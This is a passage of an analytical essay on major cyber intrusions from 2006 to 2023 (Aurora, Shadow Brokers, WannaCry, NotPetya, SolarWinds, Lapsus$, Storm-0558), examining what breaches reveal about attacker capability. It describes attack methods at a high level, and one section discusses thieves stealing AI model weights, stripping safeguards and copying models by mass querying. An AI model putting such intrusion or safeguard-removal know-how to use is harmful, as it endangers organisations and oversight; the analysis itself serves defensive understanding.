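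APT1's earliest known intrusions date from 2006, at least three years before Google found its own intruders. The group kept its access for an average of 356 days in the 91 cases where Mandiant could measure the duration. It stayed in one network for at least 1,764 days, almost five years. Many intrusions probably began earlier than the recorded dates, because digital evidence disappears.

McAfee had already published more detailed dates for another campaign. *Revealed*, an August 2011 report by Dmitri Alperovitch, who led McAfee's threat research, describes logs from a server that one group of attackers had used since at least mid-2006. Alperovitch identified 71 victims and listed the month in which each intrusion began. The table counts these intrusions by year, with a separate column for defense contractors and security firms because they are the victims most likely to have been well defended,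 although some may have had weak security.

| Year the intrusion began | All victims | Defense contractors and security firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 7 | 0 |
| 2007 | 22 | 5 |
| 2008 | 18 | 4 |
| 2009 | 21 | 6 |
| 2010 | 3 | 0 |

Sixty-six of the 71 intrusions began before December 2009. The likely hard targets made up 23 percent of new victims in 2007, 22 percent in 2008 and 29 percent in 2009, but there were too few cases for the rise to be evidence of a shift toward them. The number of new victims fell sharply in 2010. Alperovitch thought this was because defenders had learned to recognize the group's software, so it had moved to new programs and servers that these logs did not cover.

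Google's announcement therefore came before most of the public reports about espionage against companies, but after many of the intrusions they described. A researcher who dated breaches by when they became public would have seen a wave that started with Google and spread to others, even though it was well under way in 2007 when measured by date of first access. Perlroth writes that Mandiant had already come across the group that broke into Google, and that the US National Security Agency was tracking it along with more than two dozen other Chinese groups.

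Google was early to go public partly because it noticed the intruders quickly, while many other victims took months or years to notice theirs or never did. Markoff reported that at one well-known Silicon Valley company, investigators looking into the 2009 attacks found signs of intrusions going back more than two years. Google also chose to disclose the attack, announcing it along with a threat to leave China over censorship. A spokesman told Helft and Markoff that Google wanted to alert activists who might be in danger. According to Google executives, the vast majority of the other companies still had not acknowledged the attacks by April 2010.

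A well-defended victim can thus help detect attacks on others. While tracing the company's intruders, Google's investigators found other victims and warned them, much as FireEye's 2020 disclosure later alerted others. But such warnings depend on the victim's monitoring and willingness to talk, not on the attackers' skill.

Espionage may still have grown after Google's announcement. APT1 broke into at least 17 new victims in January 2011, compared with an average of about 1.7 a month over the seven years that Mandiant studied. If January's pace was typical of the period after 2010, the Google breach came before a real increase, though not before the start of the campaign. But Mandiant (2013) warned that the number of new victims it found each year might have risen only because the firm had grown and victims had become more aware of espionage. Google's announcement probably contributed to that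 awareness, so it may have caused some of the apparent increase.

### The case that these attacks were a step up

Some investigators thought the Google attack was something new. Alperovitch told Wired in January 2010 that McAfee had never seen such a sophisticated attack on commercial companies outside the defense industry (*Operation Aurora* (2010)). Eli Jellenc of iDefense Labs, a security firm helping some of the victims, told The Washington Post that attackers usually used one type of malicious code per target. These attackers used several types against several targets in a single campaign, which Jellenc called "a marked leap in coordination".

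The choice of what to steal also suggests growing ambition. Unlike a manufacturer's blueprints, Gaia and SecurID both help control who can log in, so a thief who understood either one might be able to get into many other accounts or companies.

Damballa disagreed and called the attack "more amateur than average". Its verdict also covered the unrelated Vietnamese campaign, so it is unreliable. After McAfee's correction, Damballa's Ollmann accepted in *Remember Aurora–and Other Botnets* that the remaining attack was probably one of the more sophisticated of those McAfee had originally grouped together, but he still wanted more evidence for the larger claims. Damballa specialized in the servers that attackers use to control infected machines, and Ollmann wrote that the use of a zero-day made no difference to its analysis. Damballa was therefore ignoring some of the best evidence of skill.

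A better reason for doubt is that the intruders may not have faced strong defenses once inside. George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer, said in CRN's *RSA* that many companies guarded their financial systems closely but left their source code open to anyone who got into the network. Google's staff disagreed about how ready they had been. One engineer compared the company's security to that of a nuclear enrichment plant, but Heather Adkins, who ran the information security team, recalled, "We weren't trained to think about spies."

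Alperovitch's later work also makes the attacks look less novel. By August 2011 reporters were asking whether intrusions like those at RSA and Lockheed Martin were new, and he replied that they had gone on "relentlessly for at least a half decade". The group in his logs had broken into one security firm in December 2007 and another in February 2008. He could still have been right that the Google attack was unusually sophisticated for an attack on commercial companies, because the logs record who the victims were but not how hard it was to break in.

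The Google and RSA thefts are good evidence of the attackers' ambition but weak evidence that the best attackers had become more capable. Both intrusions combined a zero-day with a simple trick on an employee, and a well-funded intelligence service could probably have done the same some years earlier if it had wanted to. The evidence of a rise in capability would be stronger if the same attackers had previously tried and failed to break into either company, but none of the investigators reported that.

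### What a forecaster could have concluded in early 2010

A forecaster who read Google's statement in January 2010 could rightly have concluded that there were many more victims than the public knew about. Google had said there were at least twenty others, and few had come forward. Ten months earlier, Canadian researchers had described GhostNet, a spying operation based in China that had infected thousands of computers in hundreds of government organizations. An analyst quoted in Dark Reading's *Spear-Phishing Attacks Out Of China Targeted Source Code, Intellectual Property* said the methods matched Chinese espionage going back to 2001. A sensible forecaster would have predicted that more companies would discover old intrusions and that some would eventually announce them.

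Inferring that attackers had only just become able to break into such companies would have been a mistake. Suppose that spies break into twenty major companies a year and each victim has a 2 percent chance of announcing it. The probability that none of the sixty victims over three years makes an announcement is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 percent. Several years without an announcement would therefore be weak evidence that no break-ins were happening, and the first announcement would be equally weak evidence that something had changed.

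The forecaster also had no firm basis for blaming the Chinese government. Mandiant itself said that month that the government might have authorized such intrusions, but that there was "no way to determine the extent of its involvement". The firm changed its position only after three more years of investigations.

When the theft of Gaia's code became public in April, it was a reason to expect attacks on other companies that make login systems, though nobody could have predicted the RSA breach in particular. In January 2010, the most useful thing a company with valuable secrets could do was search its own network for intruders who might have been there for years.

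## The NSA's leaked hacking tools, 2016 and 2017

In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published many of the hacking tools of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which hacks foreign networks to gather intelligence. Two of the most damaging cyberattacks in recent history followed. The leak had much wider effects than the RSA breach, in which the thieves used what they took against one of RSA's customers.

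### From the first leak to NotPetya

On August 13, 2016, a new Twitter account in the group's name announced an auction of NSA tools and posted a free sample (Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*). Several of the tools exploited unfixed flaws in commercial firewalls. Within days, experts quoted in The Washington Post's *NSA exploitation of software flaws poses risk* (2016) warned that the release could endanger companies and government agencies worldwide.

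The group also had one of the NSA's most prized tools for attacking Windows. Goodin reported in *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* that once the agency learned of this, it privately told Microsoft about the flaw the tool exploited. Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017 (*MS17-010*, 2017). Two days later US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, urged users to install the fix (*Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability*, 2017). US-CERT warned that a remote attacker could take control of a computer, but did not mention that anyone already had a working exploit.

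On April 14, 2017, the Shadow Brokers published their last large collection, which included EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Malware that used it could spread through a network without anyone clicking on anything.

WannaCry, a ransomware program that used EternalBlue, began spreading on May 12. The White House later blamed North Korea and said the attack had locked more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries (MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017)). It put the cost in the billions of dollars (Reuters' *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017)). Britain's National Audit Office gave lower figures in its *Investigation* (2017), with more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. On the evening of May 12, a researcher activated a "kill switch" in the program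 that stopped it from locking more machines.

The National Audit Office found that WannaCry infected 34 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service (NHS), and disrupted at least 46 more. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that the NHS had cancelled about 19,000 appointments, but nobody worked out the total cost.

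NotPetya followed on June 27. Russian military intelligence hid it in accounting software that Ukrainian firms used for their taxes, and it reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. It looked like ransomware, but its makers had not kept track of the codes needed to unlock victims' files. The White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history.

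Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly. These companies reported about $1.8 billion in total costs, with the largest at the drug maker Merck ($670 million) and the delivery company FedEx ($400 million). Crosignani and colleagues conservatively estimated that the companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion. These figures exclude every victim in Ukraine, where the security firm ESET found 80 percent of the damage (Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018)). The usual estimate of about $10 billion for NotPetya's total damage is therefore probably too low if it is meant to include customers' losses.

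### The time defenders had

| Warning | Days before WannaCry | Days before NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| First Shadow Brokers release, August 13, 2016 | 272 | 318 |
| Microsoft's fix, March 14, 2017 | 59 | 105 |
| Publication of EternalBlue, April 14, 2017 | 28 | 74 |
| WannaCry, May 12, 2017 | – | 46 |

The first warning came nine months before WannaCry but gave defenders little to act on. They could update their firewalls as the makers released fixes, retire old systems and improve their backups. The Windows flaw was not yet public, so they could not fix it.

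Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017, and most of WannaCry's victims could have installed it before the attack. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, sent trusts alerts about the fix on March 17 and April 28. Every NHS organization that WannaCry infected had either not installed the fix or was running a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the fix was available. Better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected even the organizations that had not installed it.

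About 5 percent of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, and Microsoft released a fix for XP only after the attack. Until then, hospitals could only isolate those machines from the rest of the network. The health department also had no formal way to check whether trusts had acted on the alerts. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none passed.

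NotPetya was harder to stop. It could infect one computer that lacked the fix, take passwords from that computer's memory and use them to enter computers that had the fix. A company that updated 99 percent of its 45,000 PCs would still have 450 PCs where NotPetya could start. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers over ten days and lost about $300 million. In its case study of the attack on Maersk, Columbia SIPA (2022) stresses dividing a network into separate parts and having a solid plan for recovering data. The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated.

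### A group that had the tools earlier

The Shadow Brokers obtained and published the NSA's tools, and other attackers then used them. In 2019 the security firm Symantec found that a spying group it calls Buckeye had already been using related tools before the leak (Symantec's *Buckeye*). Symantec does not name countries, but CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for EU institutions, describes the group as Chinese.

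Buckeye is first known to have used an NSA tool on March 31, 2016, when it attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. This was four and a half months before the Shadow Brokers' first post and more than a year before they released EternalBlue. Buckeye installed a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA program for keeping hidden access to a computer. To install it, Buckeye used its own exploit, which combined a previously unreported Windows flaw with one that two of the leaked NSA tools also used.

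Symantec could not establish how Buckeye got DoublePulsar. Buckeye's version differed from the one the Shadow Brokers later published. Buckeye also never used the NSA's program for managing its hacking tools, so the group probably had only a few of those tools. Symantec's best-supported explanation is that Buckeye captured network traffic during an NSA attack and rebuilt the tool from it. Symantec found less support for theft from a poorly secured server or a leak by an insider.

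If Buckeye did rebuild the tool, the NSA lost it by using it, without a break-in at the agency, so a count of breaches at elite defenders could not have included the loss. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News it was surprising that the group had used the tools for two years "without anyone noticing".

The NSA may also have relied too much on its own monitoring. According to Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative’s ‘Mistake’* (2016), the agency had known for about three years that someone had left some of its tools exposed on a remote computer. It adjusted its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools. The sensors found no such use against American or allied targets, so the agency did not feel obliged to warn the manufacturers immediately. But Belgium is an American ally, so either the sensors missed Buckeye's attack there or the NSA had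 not set them to look for that tool.

However, Buckeye does not appear to have caused the mass attacks. Symantec found it using the tools against only a few targets, probably to steal information. This skilled group had an NSA tool for more than a year without mass attacks following, while WannaCry came four weeks after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

### Better tools without better attackers

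Fifteen months after the first post, investigators still did not know whether the Shadow Brokers had hacked the NSA, received the tools from an insider, or both. The leak is therefore not clear evidence that attackers had become good enough to beat one of the world's best-defended organizations. Some of the tool kits were complete, as if an employee had copied them onto a memory stick. Other files seemed to come from different times, and some were presentations that no hacker would have left on a remote computer by accident. In a separate case, Russian hackers had taken NSA tools from the home computer of a developer who should not have had them there, which required much less skill than breaking into the agency.

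Whatever the cause, the loss of the tools itself helped later attackers, whereas some breaches only reveal that attackers have become more skilled. Spies skilled enough to break into an agency can break into other organizations whether or not anyone discovers the first intrusion. EternalBlue let attackers do things they might not have managed by themselves. Without the leak, North Korea and Russia would have needed another way to spread their malware so quickly, though Russia would probably still have attacked Ukraine.

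The victims also differ, because more skilled attackers should get into more hard targets, whereas a published exploit works against anyone who has not installed the fix. A forecaster who took the NSA's loss as a sign of better attackers would have expected more breaches at agencies and security firms. What the group had taken was instead a reason to worry about every organization that was slow to update Windows, and that worry proved correct. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen" (Fortune (2017)).

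### What the rate ratio would have recorded

If the group of fifty elite defenders included the NSA and the others reported their usual five breaches in 2016, the NSA's loss would bring the total to six, or 12 per hundred organizations. With 5.4 breaches per hundred ordinary organizations, as in the earlier example, the rate ratio would rise from 1.9 to 2.2. Nobody would have considered that increase unusual, because six or more breaches would occur by chance in 38 percent of years.

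In 2017, WannaCry infected 14 percent of NHS trusts. If it had infected ordinary organizations everywhere at that rate, their breach rate would have risen to 19.8 per hundred. Elite breaches were back at five, so the ratio would have fallen to 0.5. The NHS was hit harder than most organizations, so the true drop would have been smaller. But the ratio would still have reached its lowest point in the year when attackers were using some of the best hacking tools ever made.

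The result also depends on what counts as a breach. NHS Digital believed that WannaCry's makers took no patient data. A database limited to stolen or exposed data would have recorded no breaches at the infected trusts, so they would not have lowered the ratio. If researchers counted campaigns instead of victims, WannaCry would be a single event.

The NSA's loss is just as hard to classify. None of the leaked files dates from after 2013, so the theft may have happened three years before it was discovered. If an operative left the tools on an outside computer, the thieves may never have entered the NSA's own systems.

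Sorting organizations by size would also give a misleading result, because large trusts' breach rate rose faster than small ones' for reasons other than attackers learning to beat better defenses. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 had more staff than the median trust, which would happen only about 3 percent of the time if size made no difference. The National Audit Office attributes this to WannaCry spreading automatically through large Windows networks and to merged trusts struggling to combine their systems.

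### When stolen model weights could have the same effect

*Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) used the Shadow Brokers as an example of powerful hacking tools reaching the wrong people. Someone who stole a model's weights would have a general tool for finding flaws instead of a collection of exploits. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the thief could remove the model's safeguards and distribute it widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, though the leading developers' security is probably not strong enough to stop a determined state.

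Such a theft would lead to a wave of attacks only if the model were much better at hacking than the tools those attackers already had. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, the security company AISLE gave small, free models the code containing some of the flaws Mythos had found, and they produced much of the same analysis (Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026)). But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, and Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part was finding flaws among millions of lines.

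*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the gap between closed and open models on hacking tasks as real but narrowing. If open models are four to seven months behind, as AISI's comparison suggested, publishing a closed model's stolen weights would give attackers its hacking ability about four to seven months sooner. Even four months is longer than the 74 days between EternalBlue's publication and the NotPetya attack.

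The thief would also have to share the model. A state that kept it for spying would be more like Buckeye than the Shadow Brokers. Selling access to the public would take a lot of hardware, and Banerjee, in an informal forum post, doubts that a state such as Russia has enough to compete with OpenAI on price. Publishing the weights would avoid that problem for the thief, but everyone else would still need computers powerful enough to run the model, whereas EternalBlue needed no special hardware. Defenders also could not protect themselves with a single update, as they could when Microsoft fixed the flaws that EternalBlue used, because the model could keep finding new ones.

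Attackers may not need a model's weights to copy its abilities. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities by sending the models millions of requests and training their own on the answers. If Buckeye rebuilt DoublePulsar from captured traffic, it also copied a tool by observing it in use. A company whose model is copied this way may have no break-in to report.

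## FireEye and the SolarWinds compromise of 2020

Four years after the Shadow Brokers' first post, hackers stole a smaller set of attack tools from FireEye, an American security firm that then owned Mandiant. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021), given to Congress, describes how the company found out. In late November 2020, an alert showed that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but FireEye's staff checked anyway and learned that the employee had not registered it.

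More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the investigation. On December 8 the company announced that a state had probably broken in. The intruders had taken tools that FireEye uses to test its customers' defenses. None of the tools exploited a zero-day, and FireEye released more than 500 free countermeasures against them. By late February 2021 it had seen no sign of anyone using the stolen tools, so the theft had none of the consequences of the EternalBlue leak.

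FireEye still did not know how the intruders had got in. After following almost every other lead, its analysts took apart the code of Orion, a program many organizations use to monitor and manage their networks. They found a backdoor (a hidden way in) inside official updates from Orion's maker, SolarWinds. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published its findings the next day in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). In April 2021 the American and British governments blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the compromise, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023).

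### Twenty-three months from entry to disclosure

SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* says the intruders had been in the company's systems for at least nine months by October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into Orion unnoticed. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by Congress's auditors, also dates the break-in to as early as January 2019.

| Event | Date | Months since entry |
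|---|---|---|
| Intruders enter SolarWinds | January 2019 | 0 |
| They test their method on Orion | October 2019 | 9 |
| SolarWinds unknowingly begins releasing tampered updates | March 2020 | 14 |
| US Justice Department notices odd traffic from an Orion server | Late May 2020 | 16 |
| FireEye finds intruders in its own network | Late November 2020 | 22 |
| FireEye discloses its breach | December 8, 2020 | 23 |
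| FireEye reveals the tampered updates | December 13, 2020 | 23 |

Almost all of the delay was dwell time, the time intruders spend in a network before anyone detects them. FireEye announced its breach about two weeks after the first alert and published the cause five days later. One of the tampered files carried a SolarWinds signature from March 24, 2020, so customers were at risk for up to 264 days before anyone warned them. By then, the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for about 700 days. *M-Trends 2022* (2022) gives a median dwell time of 24 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2020.

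Mandia did not tell Congress when the intruders first entered FireEye. If they got in as soon as the first tampered updates came out, they were there for about eight months. But in his statement Mandia dated the compromise to "late 2020", which suggests a shorter stay.

### Eighteen thousand downloads, about a hundred victims

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a tampered update, and early news reports often wrongly gave this as the number of organizations the hackers had broken into. Some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. SolarWinds estimated from a sample of internet traffic data that the hackers had broken into fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor.

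*U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reported that the White House counted at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as victims. The White House total may be slightly higher because the same hackers also used other ways in. By either count, they exploited roughly 0.6 percent of the customers that had downloaded the update.

The hackers chose those few carefully. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Opening Statement* describes some of the technology companies among the victims as having "the best cybersecurity in the world". Choosing such targets would have greatly increased the rate ratio. Suppose ten of the fifty elite defenders in the earlier example were victims, in addition to the usual five breaches a year. The elite rate would triple to 30 per hundred, while about a hundred victims would hardly change the rate among millions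 of ordinary organizations. The ratio would rise from 1.9 to 5.6, and the count of 15 would be well above the alarm threshold of ten.

That alarm would be hard to interpret, because one weak supplier had given the hackers a way into all ten. The SEC's *Complaint* (2023), which accused SolarWinds of misleading investors, alleges that the hackers used stolen passwords to connect from a device the company did not manage. An engineer had warned in August 2018 that someone exploiting this weakness could "basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, according to its notice *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), so these remain allegations. SolarWinds said it did not know exactly how the hackers got in, but it ruled out their having used a known flaw that it had failed to fix.

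The hackers' actions after they got in are better evidence of skill. They stayed hidden for months in networks whose owners were good at finding intruders, and FireEye called their efforts to avoid detection some of the best it had seen. FireEye had a reason to describe its attackers as exceptional, because it had just been breached, but the fact that so many organizations took so long to detect them supports its description. But as with the Google and RSA thefts, nobody has shown that the same attackers could not have done this a few years earlier.

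### The organizations that noticed earlier

FireEye was the first to find the cause, but others had already seen signs of the compromise. According to a Wired report quoted by Schneier (2023) in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, the Justice Department noticed in late May 2020 that a server running a trial version of Orion was contacting an unfamiliar system. The department brought in Mandiant and Microsoft. Investigators suspected a flaw in Orion, but SolarWinds' engineers could not find one. The inquiry stalled in July, and the department bought Orion a month later.

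FireEye's own investigators had therefore seen part of the same campaign six months before the company's announcement.

Volexity, another security firm, found the hackers in a think tank's network in June and July. According to SecurityWeek, it concluded that the infection had probably come through the SolarWinds server but could not tell how. The SEC's complaint describes another warning, from an unnamed security firm in October. SolarWinds employees allegedly recognized the similarity to an incident that a government agency had reported in June, but told the firm they had seen nothing like it, and one of them messaged "Well I just lied" to a colleague during the call.

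Palo Alto Networks (2020), also a security firm, wrote that its software had blocked an attempted attack on one of its SolarWinds servers. The company "thought this was an isolated incident" until FireEye published its findings.

Most of these early observers were security firms or had hired one. Mandia testified that most other victims did not know about the intrusions until the police or a business partner, such as FireEye or Microsoft, told them. Even some federal agencies monitored their networks poorly, and in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021), an official said the government could not defend a network it could not see.

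A simple model shows how strongly this can affect which breach comes to light first. Suppose that hackers get into 100 organizations on the same day. Five are elite defenders, each with a 2 percent chance per month of tracing the intrusion to its source. The other 95 each have a 0.04 percent chance. The probability that an elite defender gets there first is roughly

(5 × 2) ÷ (5 × 2 + 95 × 0.04) ≈ 72 percent

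and the first discovery takes about seven months on average. Elite defenders are only 5 percent of the victims, yet the first breach that the public hears about will usually be at one of them. An observer might then conclude that the hackers started with the hardest targets and moved on to easier ones, although they entered all 100 at once.

The figures are invented, but something similar happened in December 2020. FireEye announced its breach five days before the tampered Orion updates became public, although the hackers had been exploiting Orion customers for months. Like Google's breach in 2010, FireEye's was an early sign that other intrusions would be discovered, but those intrusions had already happened.

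FireEye had an advantage in December partly because it had its own intrusion to explain and enough skilled staff to keep investigating. The earlier investigators each had only one puzzling server. Combining the reports from the Justice Department, Volexity and the unnamed firm would have revealed Orion as the common factor, perhaps by October. Mandia proposed that a small group of agencies and security companies share such information confidentially, partly because companies fear lawsuits and a fall in their share price. FireEye would presumably have belonged to the group and benefited from it, but the missed warnings are still a good argument for the idea.

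### Exchange, Kaseya and 3CX

Several other attacks that reached many organizations through shared software came to light after December 2020. According to *Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, a supply-chain attack has at least two stages. Hackers first compromise a supplier, then use it to attack another supplier or the final target. The SolarWinds compromise clearly fits this definition.

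In March 2021, Microsoft reported that hackers were exploiting zero-days in Exchange Server, email software that many organizations run on their own machines. The White House blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. Both the country and the method differed from those in the SolarWinds compromise, since the Exchange hackers exploited flaws in the product and did not need to tamper with Microsoft's updates. GAO's account gives no sign that SolarWinds led to the Exchange attacks. The SolarWinds case did shape the government's response to them. Officials set up a similar coordination group and involved private companies more closely.

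The Exchange attacks also show that elite defenders are not always the ones who expose spies. Mandiant describes investigating criminals who had broken into Exchange servers to mine cryptocurrency, and discovering two state-backed groups in the same networks.

In July 2021 the criminal group REvil exploited flaws in Kaseya software that IT service companies use to manage their customers' computers. REvil spread ransomware through those companies, and Kaseya estimated that the attack affected up to 1,500 businesses. Red Canary's *2022 Threat Detection Report* (2022) lists Kaseya alongside SolarWinds among the major supply-chain compromises of 2021.

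The Kaseya attack was a larger version of attacks that criminals were already making on service companies before FireEye's disclosure, even though it looks like the best example of a method spreading from spies to criminals and from elite defenders to small businesses. According to the SEC's complaint, at least nine service companies suffered attacks through SolarWinds' own remote-management products in the first half of 2020, some involving ransomware.

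The closest match came in March 2023, when security companies found malicious code in the desktop calling app of 3CX, a business phone company. Investigators linked the attack to North Korea. The hackers got into 3CX after an employee installed a trading program that had also been tampered with, so one supply-chain attack led to another. There is no public evidence that the success of the SolarWinds compromise encouraged them, though it may have. They also had older examples to copy, including NotPetya, whose early stages the Atlantic Council's *Deep impact* classes as a supply-chain attack.

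### Counting supply-chain attacks before and after

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, keeps a list of known supply-chain attacks. Herr (2021) counted 103 from 2010 to 2020, or about nine a year. *Software supply chain security* (Loomis, Scott and colleagues, 2023) gives the list's total as 82 in the 2020 edition, 117 in 2021 and 168 in 2023. The list grew by 51 attacks in roughly the last two years, or about 25 a year, which might mean that the yearly rate of attacks nearly tripled after SolarWinds.

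However, the list had grown by 35 entries between the 2020 and 2021 editions, faster than it grew afterwards. New entries can include old attacks that researchers have only just found, so the list's growth is a poor measure of how many attacks happened each year. Sorting the entries by attack date would help, but SolarWinds also led more people to look for such attacks. Definitions also differ. Red Canary's list of supply-chain compromises includes Log4j, a flaw in a free program that many other programs use to keep logs. Log4j would not meet ODNI's definition, because nobody had to attack a supplier to exploit it.

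Mandiant recorded a much larger rise in supply-chain attacks, but most of it came from the SolarWinds campaign. Among intrusions where Mandiant could identify the way in, supply-chain attacks rose from less than 1 percent in 2020 to 17 percent in 2021. SolarWinds accounted for 86 percent of the 2021 supply-chain cases, and the hackers had entered many of those victims' networks before the first public report. Without those cases, the share would be just under 3 percent, which would still be an increase, though probably based on few cases.

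In Dark Reading's *3 Flaws, 1 War Dominated Cyber-Threat Landscape in 2022*, Mandiant analyst Luke McNamara compared a surge in attacks that used Log4j to the one after SolarWinds and warned that a spike from a single incident does not necessarily mean a large-scale trend. About two years after the discovery of the SolarWinds compromise, Mandiant cited Google Cloud research that found a sharp increase in supply-chain attacks in almost every sector, but wrote that the industry had seen nothing to rival SolarWinds in scale and scope.

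## Breaches of Microsoft and the Lapsus$ victims, 2021 to 2024

A state intelligence service spent more than a year preparing the SolarWinds compromise. Over the next three years, attackers also breached some of the best-defended organizations with much less effort. In three prominent cases, they used weaknesses that could be exploited without any new hacking ability, so a forecaster who took these breaches as a sign of better attackers would have raised a false alarm.

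### Teenagers against technology companies

Lapsus$ was a criminal group based mainly in Britain and Brazil, with eight to ten known members in April 2022. From late 2021 to late 2022 it attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies. Its victims included Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung, Uber and Okta, which manages logins for other businesses. The group stole source code, threatened to publish it, and let its followers on the messaging app Telegram vote on whom to attack next.

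In August 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had committed offenses against Nvidia and the British mobile network EE, according to Bloomberg Law's *Teenagers Convicted of Uber and Nvidia Lapsus$ UK Hacks* (2023). One of them had also attacked Uber, the financial company Revolut and the game developer Rockstar in September 2022, working alone while on police bail. Prosecutors said he caused nearly $3 million of damage to Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *Lapsus$ Hacker Targeted Uber, Revolut, Grand Theft Auto Maker, London Jury Finds* (2023).

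In March 2022 Microsoft described how Lapsus$ worked. Its members bought stolen passwords, paid employees for access, talked help desks into resetting logins, and took over phone numbers to receive the codes that many companies use as a second login check. They had just used similar methods to steal some of Microsoft's own source code. Microsoft said they had got into a single account with limited access, and that it interrupted the theft partway through because they had boasted about it.

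In 2022, the US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts, to study major cyber incidents. Its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes the attacks as "consistently effective" against some of the best-defended companies in the world, although Lapsus$ did not use new zero-days. The Board put much of the blame on weak second login checks, especially codes sent by text message or phone call. It also found that companies often overlooked the risks from their contractors. Board member Robert Joyce wrote that the hackers had used "surprisingly low-cost and well-known techniques" (Joyce (2023), in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks*).

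Some members of the wider circle of groups the Board studied had more advanced skills, such as disabling security software. But they generally used tools other people had built, and not all of Lapsus$'s attacks succeeded. Organizations with several working layers of defense held up best, particularly those that used an app or a hardware device for the second login check and quickly noticed suspicious account activity. Strong defenses still worked against these attackers, which is evidence that peak capability had not risen.

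Lapsus$ shows the risk of judging attackers' progress by who they are. In 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a teenager working alone broke into Uber and Rockstar. If that happened in 2026, many people would assume that AI had made it possible. One thing that had changed by 2022 was the market for stolen access, where anyone could buy a working login for a chosen company without knowing how to steal one.

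Similar attacks did follow the breaches. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) says attacks in September 2023 reinforced its findings about Lapsus$. A forecaster in 2022 could have predicted that other criminals would copy these methods, but not that they would become better at defeating strong defenses.

### Officials' email in Microsoft's cloud

On June 15, 2023, security staff at the US State Department noticed unusual access to the department's email. A Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had been reading mail stored in Microsoft's cloud since at least the middle of May. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group got into accounts at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China.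 The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

When someone logs in, Microsoft's system issues a token and signs it with a secret key so that other Microsoft services can verify it. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key created in 2016 and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw unknown to Microsoft, its business email service accepted the forged tokens too. Together, the key and the flaw let the group open almost any account on that service.

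Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing consumer keys after the process led to a major outage. It had been replacing those keys by hand, although its separate login system for businesses already replaced keys automatically. It also had no automatic warning about old keys that still worked.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Other large cloud companies had safeguards that could have blocked or exposed the forged tokens. Google, for example, had redesigned its login system after the 2009 break-in so that it could check many tokens against a record of those it had issued. Microsoft had not made a similar change. Google was also one of the attackers' first known victims. Its investigators linked Storm-0558 to the group behind the 2009 break-in, and the Board reports a link to the RSA theft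 as well, so the attackers had been interested in login systems for about fourteen years.

The case that attackers had become more skilled is stronger here than for Lapsus$. The FBI and CISA considered the operation highly sophisticated, especially in its use of login systems, and nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including that the attackers had a quantum computer that could break its encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably come from a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realized that it had no evidence of the key in any such file, but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

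Storm-0558 may have stolen the key through skill or luck. Microsoft told the Board that the group had previously used more sophisticated hidden networks and had fallen back on simpler ones after those were disrupted. At least in that respect, the group was operating below its best.

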